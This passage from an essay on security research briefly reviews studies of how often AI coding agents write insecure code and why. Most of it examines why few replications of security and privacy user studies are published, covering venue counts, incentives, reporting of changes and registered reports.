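These figures can't show that models have become less safe since the CWEval studies, because the tasks, agents and tests are different. They also can't show how often ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable, because all these benchmarks use tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make.

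Surrounding code may explain part of the difference. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure, and more secure code when it was secure. CWEval shows the same effect on a small scale. In one group of Python tasks that involve loading data from a file, the prompt imports an unsafe tool for doing so. About 80% of the working programs were insecure, usually because the model had used that tool. In JavaScript, where the standard tool is safe by default, none of the working programs were insecure.

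Asking for secure code also seems to help more in some settings than in others. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* reports that a general instruction to follow good security practice helped substantially when agents wrote a web application's server code from scratch. In the Checkmarx study, a similar instruction added only 1 to 8 percentage points on tasks in existing projects. Having the model list possible threats first and review its code afterwards raised the share of working and secure answers to between 47% and 56%, but took four to five times as much computation. Neither CWEval study of successive models included a security instruction, so their results show only how models perform without one.

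## Why so few replications are published

Few replications in computer security are published. Mack and colleagues searched 13 conferences and workshops from 2016 to 2025 for replications of security and privacy user studies. They found 24, or roughly one for every five meetings held.

### The counts

SOUPS published 11 of the 24 papers, and CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, published 6. CCS and USENIX Security published one each in the ten years, while IEEE S&P and NDSS published none. Much of the work comes from a few people. Nine of the papers had an author from the University of Bonn, and Matthew Smith co-authored eight. None of the 24 was an exact replication by Mack and colleagues' strict rule, and 17 changed more than one of the three layers (domain, method and analysis).

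In *Replication Crisis in Human-Centered Security Research*, Schmüser, Holtgrave and colleagues (2026) looked back over 20 years and found only 14 replications. According to Mack and colleagues, they searched titles and abstracts for the word "replication", and all 14 papers came from SOUPS and EuroUSEC, a European workshop on usable security. Mack and colleagues also searched for "reproduce" and "repeat", but the extra words explain little of the difference between the two lists, because 10 of the 13 papers that only Mack and colleagues found have "replication" in the title or abstract. Schmüser and colleagues more likely searched fewer venues, or only the titles of recent papers. Three papers appear only on Schmüser and colleagues' list: two from before 2016 and one that wasn't a user study.

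Mack and colleagues didn't count all the user studies at these venues, so nobody knows what percentage the 24 represent. Percentages are available for computing education, which studies how people learn to program. Hao and colleagues (2019) reviewed five venues in that field, and Garcia, Lovellette and colleagues (2026) repeated the review for later years in *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research*. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (2025) reports a higher percentage for a journal about how people work with machines.

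| Where | Years | Replications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and privacy user studies, 13 venues | 2016–2025 | 24 | unknown |
| Computing education, 5 venues | 2009–2018 | 54 of 2,269 | 2.4% |
| Computing education, same venues | 2019–2025 | 63 of 2,516 | 2.5% |
| *Human Factors* (journal) | 2020–2024 | about 47 of 550 | 8.6% |
| Internet Measurement Conference | 2025–2026 | 6 of 149 | 4.0% |

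The last row counts titles that mention replication in ACM SIGCOMM's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 and its list for 2026. The conference covers all kinds of network measurement, so only some of its papers are about security.

Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for technical security research, such as work on attacks, fuzzers and malware detectors. For research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, there is only a small pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). One person checked ten papers and found no independent verification in any of them. With such a small sample, the true share of papers with independent verification could still be as high as 28%.

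### Replications under other names

The true number of replications in security is probably higher than these searches suggest, because researchers often replicate earlier work without calling their paper a replication. Pendlebury and colleagues' study of Android malware detectors, for instance, began with a replication. Survey papers contain replications too. In the *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) for its security conference, USENIX mentions that a systematization paper might include "new experiments to replicate and compare previous solutions". Nearly everyone who proposes a new tool also re-runs a few older ones for comparison.

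Garcia and colleagues have some evidence on how many replications a keyword search misses. They asked computing education researchers to name replications they had written, and received 16 that were already in print. Their own search or the 2019 one had found ten of these. Of the other six, four contained no word beginning with "replicat", and two weren't identified as replications in the text. If the searches in security missed the same share, there would be about 38 replications instead of 24, which is still fewer than four a year. That estimate is a guess from a small sample.

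Comparisons with older tools are a poor substitute for replications, though. They are often biased towards the new tool, and readers of the older paper can't easily find a re-test in another paper's results table. Re-tests in surveys are more useful because survey authors often have no rival tool to promote.

### Testing the explanations

Researchers often blame the demand for novelty. Garcia and colleagues surveyed 116 computing education researchers, and 58% of those who wrote comments mentioned it. Only 15% mentioned reviewer bias, so many of them seem to think the problem extends beyond peer review.

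In *This Paper is Quite Unusual*, Hosseini, Böttger and colleagues (2026) describe submitting metascience, the study of how research is done, to major security conferences. They blame their difficulties on evaluation criteria that equate novelty with technical innovation. This is one group's account of its own submissions, and metascience papers are not the same as replications. But a replication would have the same trouble, because it usually contains no new technique. The 2026 USENIX call for papers invites work that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results", yet lists originality among the criteria for every submission.

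Most of the unpublished replications in the survey by Garcia and colleagues appear never to have been submitted. As a rough estimate, the averages reported by 29 people who had done replications work out to about 77 studies, of which they submitted 57 and published 47. So about 20 studies never reached a reviewer, while reviewers rejected at most 10. Reviewers could be indirectly responsible for some of the 20, since some people may not have submitted because they expected a rejection. The respondents were also volunteers with an interest in the subject. Still, the figures suggest that a submitted replication is more likely to be published than its reputation implies, at least in that field.

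The outcome of a replication may also discourage authors, because confirming a finding offers little news and contradicting one can make enemies. In the education survey, 12% of those who commented mentioned contradictory results, and some feared hostility from the original authors. Security has had at least one such dispute, over NEUZZ, though the original team in that case raised specific technical objections. Garcia and colleagues also found that replications failed in 3 of 35 cases when the original and replicating teams shared an author, and in 7 of 28 when they didn't. This may be because the original authors are better at running their own studies or less willing to publish a failure.

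Some replications are hard to do because they need a lot of time or computing power. The disputed re-test of NEUZZ and similar tools took more than 11 years of processor time. But original studies need a lot of resources too, and researchers still do them. A replicator often saves the work of designing a study. When Mack and colleagues surveyed 25 researchers who had published replications, saved effort and available materials came up 19 times as reasons to replicate, and practical barriers came up only 6 times. The survey did not cover people who gave up on a replication because it needed too many resources and never published one. The resources needed probably matter mostly in relation to the reward, since a researcher who can spend six months on either a replication or a new idea will usually get more credit for the new idea.

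Missing material clearly affects which studies people choose to replicate, but it is less clear that it reduces the total number of replications. Far more security papers come with code than ten years ago, yet the number of replicated user studies has hardly changed, with 11 published from 2016 to 2020 and 13 from 2021 to 2025. The comparison is weak because a user study depends more on its questionnaire than on code, but it gives no sign that sharing material is enough to produce many replications.

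Legal and disclosure risks could discourage people from repeating attacks on real systems, and USENIX accepts such risks as reasons for withholding artifacts. Nobody appears to have measured how many replications these risks prevent. They can't be the main reason that so few user studies are replicated, because user studies seldom involve a dangerous exploit or an unpatched product. Replicating a user study normally requires new ethics approval, which can take a long time, but only 4% of those who commented in the education survey mentioned ethics.

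Fast-changing systems make exact replication harder, but they also give people a reason to replicate. In the survey by Mack and colleagues, changes in technology or circumstances came up 19 times as a motive. Half of the 24 replications appeared within two years of the original study, before much had changed. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* describes how every new AI model gives researchers a new target for attack papers. Frequent releases may therefore affect replication in another way, because someone who tries an old attack on a new model can present the result as a new attack, even if it would also make a good replication.

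The last explanation is that conferences don't ask for replications. Mack and colleagues compared the calls for papers, and their results can be set beside the number of replications at each venue:

| Venue | Does the call ask for replications? | Replications, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SOUPS | Yes, since 2016, with guidance since 2017 | 11 |
| CHI | Not in its privacy and security section | 6 |
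| EuroUSEC and USEC (workshops) | Yes, since 2016 | 3 |
| USENIX Security | As part of surveys since 2024, directly since 2025 | 1, in 2021 |
| NDSS | As part of surveys since 2025 | 0 |
| CCS, PETS and EuroS&P | No | 1 each |
| IEEE S&P and three conferences on software, the web and collaboration | No, apart from passing mentions at one of them | 0 |

Asking for replications in the call for papers seems to help a little. The search that Schmüser and colleagues used finds two replications at SOUPS before 2016 and ten since. Part of that rise may come from the conference's rule that authors should start the title with "Replication:", which makes recent papers easier to find. However, CHI published six without asking for any, and the two workshops have asked for a decade and published three. SOUPS published none in 2023 or 2024, although its call had the same wording.

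The evidence fits a lack of reward better than any practical obstacle. Costs and changing systems affect all researchers, yet one university contributed to more than a third of the published replications. Researchers there presumably had colleagues who considered this work worth doing.

### Why the published replications change the design

Replicators who change a study's design have something new to report. Eleven of the 24 replications repeated a study in another country. *Replication: No One Can Hack My Mind* (Busse, Schäfer and Smith, 2019) repeated the survey of experts and non-experts and added an experiment.

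Conference rules encourage researchers to depart from the original study. SOUPS, for example, advises against reusing outdated methods. Its 2017 call listed "full replication", with the same protocol and type of participants, as one of three categories. SOUPS dropped the categories a year later, and Mack and colleagues found no explanation. The ACM Internet Measurement Conference has a replication track, but it requires applicants to explain why their approach "will lead to new insights".

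Researchers may also find exact replication dull. In *Critical Metascience Roundup*, Rubin describes a conference talk about researchers outside security who thought exact replication was not worth the effort. They preferred partial replication because it let them explore something of their own.

Nobody has published a count of how many exact replications reviewers receive, so this evidence does not prove that reviewers reject them. Some reviewers may prefer them. One researcher in the education survey had a paper rejected by a reviewer who seemed to think that a replication had to be exact. Another complained that reviewers objected that the two groups of students were too different, although the replication was designed to study different students. The strict rule used by Mack and colleagues also makes exact replications look rarer than they are. In computing education, where literature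 reviewers seem to have used a looser definition, direct replications made up 24% of the replications found in the first period and 16% in the second.

Additions to a replication can help explain its results as well as please reviewers. In *Replication* (2026), Charnsethikul, Fattepurkar and colleagues repeated a study of password managers at a university. Contrary to the original finding, participants were unlikely to adopt a free one that the university offered. An added part of the study found that only 35% of participants knew about the offer and 15% used it. If both figures refer to the same group, about 43% of those who knew about it used it (0.15 / 0.35). The low adoption may therefore have been due more to poor publicity than to dislike of password managers, and repeating the original study alone would not have shown this.

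### Are most of them worth doing?

One of the 25 authors surveyed by Mack and colleagues wrote that most replications "aren't worth the time" because user studies are so noisy that people already expect the results to differ.

This argument has some merit. The results of two small studies will often differ by chance, so a team that repeats one at the same size may learn very little. But chance affected the original result too. If people expect that result to change in the next study, they shouldn't be basing advice or products on it, and a larger replication is the obvious way to find out whether it is reliable enough to use. The same author went on to say that the papers with the greatest impact should still be replicated.

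Schmüser and colleagues report that many of the replications they found did not confirm the original findings. Some of these failures could be due to noise, changed circumstances, or mistakes in the original studies. Published replications also aren't a random sample, since researchers may choose to replicate results they already doubt. In computing education, 46 of the 63 newer replications (73%) confirmed the original result, but more than half of the 63 shared an author with the original study.

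At the other extreme, 8 of the 25 authors thought that all studies should be replicated. Only a few replications are published each year, so researchers have to choose which studies to replicate first.

### Choosing a study and reporting the changes

SOUPS asks for replications of important or influential findings and considers another replication less valuable if many people have already tested the result. Influence is a sensible starting point, but a citation count doesn't show whether anyone relies on the finding. A good candidate is a result that somebody is about to act on, that no outside team has tested, and that the replicator can test with a large enough sample. A replicator who can't get a sample that large should probably pick another study or find partners.

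By these standards, the password-storage experiments are good candidates for replication by an outside team. The hospital phishing trial is too, because banks and schools buy similar training and don't know whether the result applies to them.

Once the study is finished, the replicator has to make clear what she changed. Mack and colleagues propose a table that lists the research question, participants, recruitment, payment, software versions, setting, measurements and analysis for both studies. A shortened version for an invented replication, in which a team repeats a hospital's phishing trial at a bank, could look like this:

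| Layer | Original | Replication | Reason for the change and its likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Does the lesson reduce clicks on phishing emails? | Same | None |
| Domain | 4,000 hospital employees | 10,000 bank employees | Tests another industry. Bank staff may be more suspicious, which leaves less room for improvement |
| Method: emails | Ten emails, some about patient records | Ten emails, some about loan applications | Emails about patients would look odd at a bank. The new ones may be easier or harder to spot |
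| Method: measurement | Clicks | Clicks and typed passwords | A mail filter can cause false clicks. Reporting clicks separately keeps the results comparable |
| Analysis | Difference between trained and untrained groups | Same | None |

Mack and colleagues want authors to justify each change and consider its effect, although their template doesn't include the last column. Filling in that column before the study begins also helps because a team that can't explain a change may decide not to make it.

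They also recommend printing the original results next to the new ones and explaining any involvement of the original authors. Eight of the 24 replications shared at least one author with the original study. (Their table of papers shows ten, if one includes a study that replicated itself and one that shared authors only with an earlier replication.) Any extra questions in the new study should come after the replicated part. Baig and colleagues did this in 2021 so that the additions would have less influence on the answers they wanted to compare.

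Mack and colleagues propose four labels for the titles of replication papers, which distinguish full from partial replications and show whether the paper adds new questions. Clear labels would make the next count of replications more reliable, though they won't persuade anyone to do one.

### Reviewing the plan first

Some journals use *registered reports* to keep a study's results from influencing whether it is published. Authors submit their question and method before collecting data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, provided that the authors follow the plan. Replicators then no longer risk rejection because their result is dull or unwelcome. Reviewers can still object that the question is unoriginal, but they do so before the team has spent months on the study.

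The best evidence on whether special issues increase the number of published replications comes from the journal *Computer Science Education*, which published a special issue of registered replications in 2022. Four of its 19 papers that year were replications, compared with one each in 2019 and 2024 and none in 2020, 2021, 2023 or 2025. Replications made up 2.5% of papers across all five venues that Garcia and colleagues examined, and would have made up about 2.3% without those four. The special issue apparently increased the number of replications that year but had no lasting effect on the field.

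Massacci and Mbaka (2026), in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, propose a permanent version for the main software engineering conferences. Researchers would publish a reviewed plan one year, and anybody could submit a shorter report on carrying it out the next year. Several teams could follow the same plan, producing near-exact replications without anyone having to ask for them. The delay would be a problem for studies of commercial AI models, which a company might withdraw before the second year. A conference could avoid the delay by letting teams start as soon as it approves the plan. The proposal has not yet been adopted.

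The Internet Measurement Conference offers a weaker form of early review. Its replication track began in 2023, according to *ACM Internet Measurement Conference 2024*. Authors first send a one-page proposal, and a small committee invites the best applicants to write a full paper. In 2026, applicants were due to hear back on 2 March, and full papers were due on 29 April. Anyone who waited for the answer before starting had about eight weeks. An invitation doesn't guarantee publication, because reviewers judge the finished paper by the same criteria as any other.

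ACM IMC's replication track has gained status since it began. In 2023, the conference planned to put only outstanding replications in its proceedings and the rest in a newsletter. Authors can now present accepted replications in the main programme. Judging by their titles, the accepted papers include three replications in each of 2025 and 2026. Without a count from before 2023, we cannot tell whether the track increased the number. It is also too early to judge the effect of USENIX Security's direct request.

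USENIX requires authors to flag replication papers when they submit them, and the Internet Measurement Conference receives a separate proposal for each one, so both already have records of the replications submitted to them. If the organisers published how many they received and accepted each year, others could see whether reviewers are rejecting replications or researchers aren't writing them.
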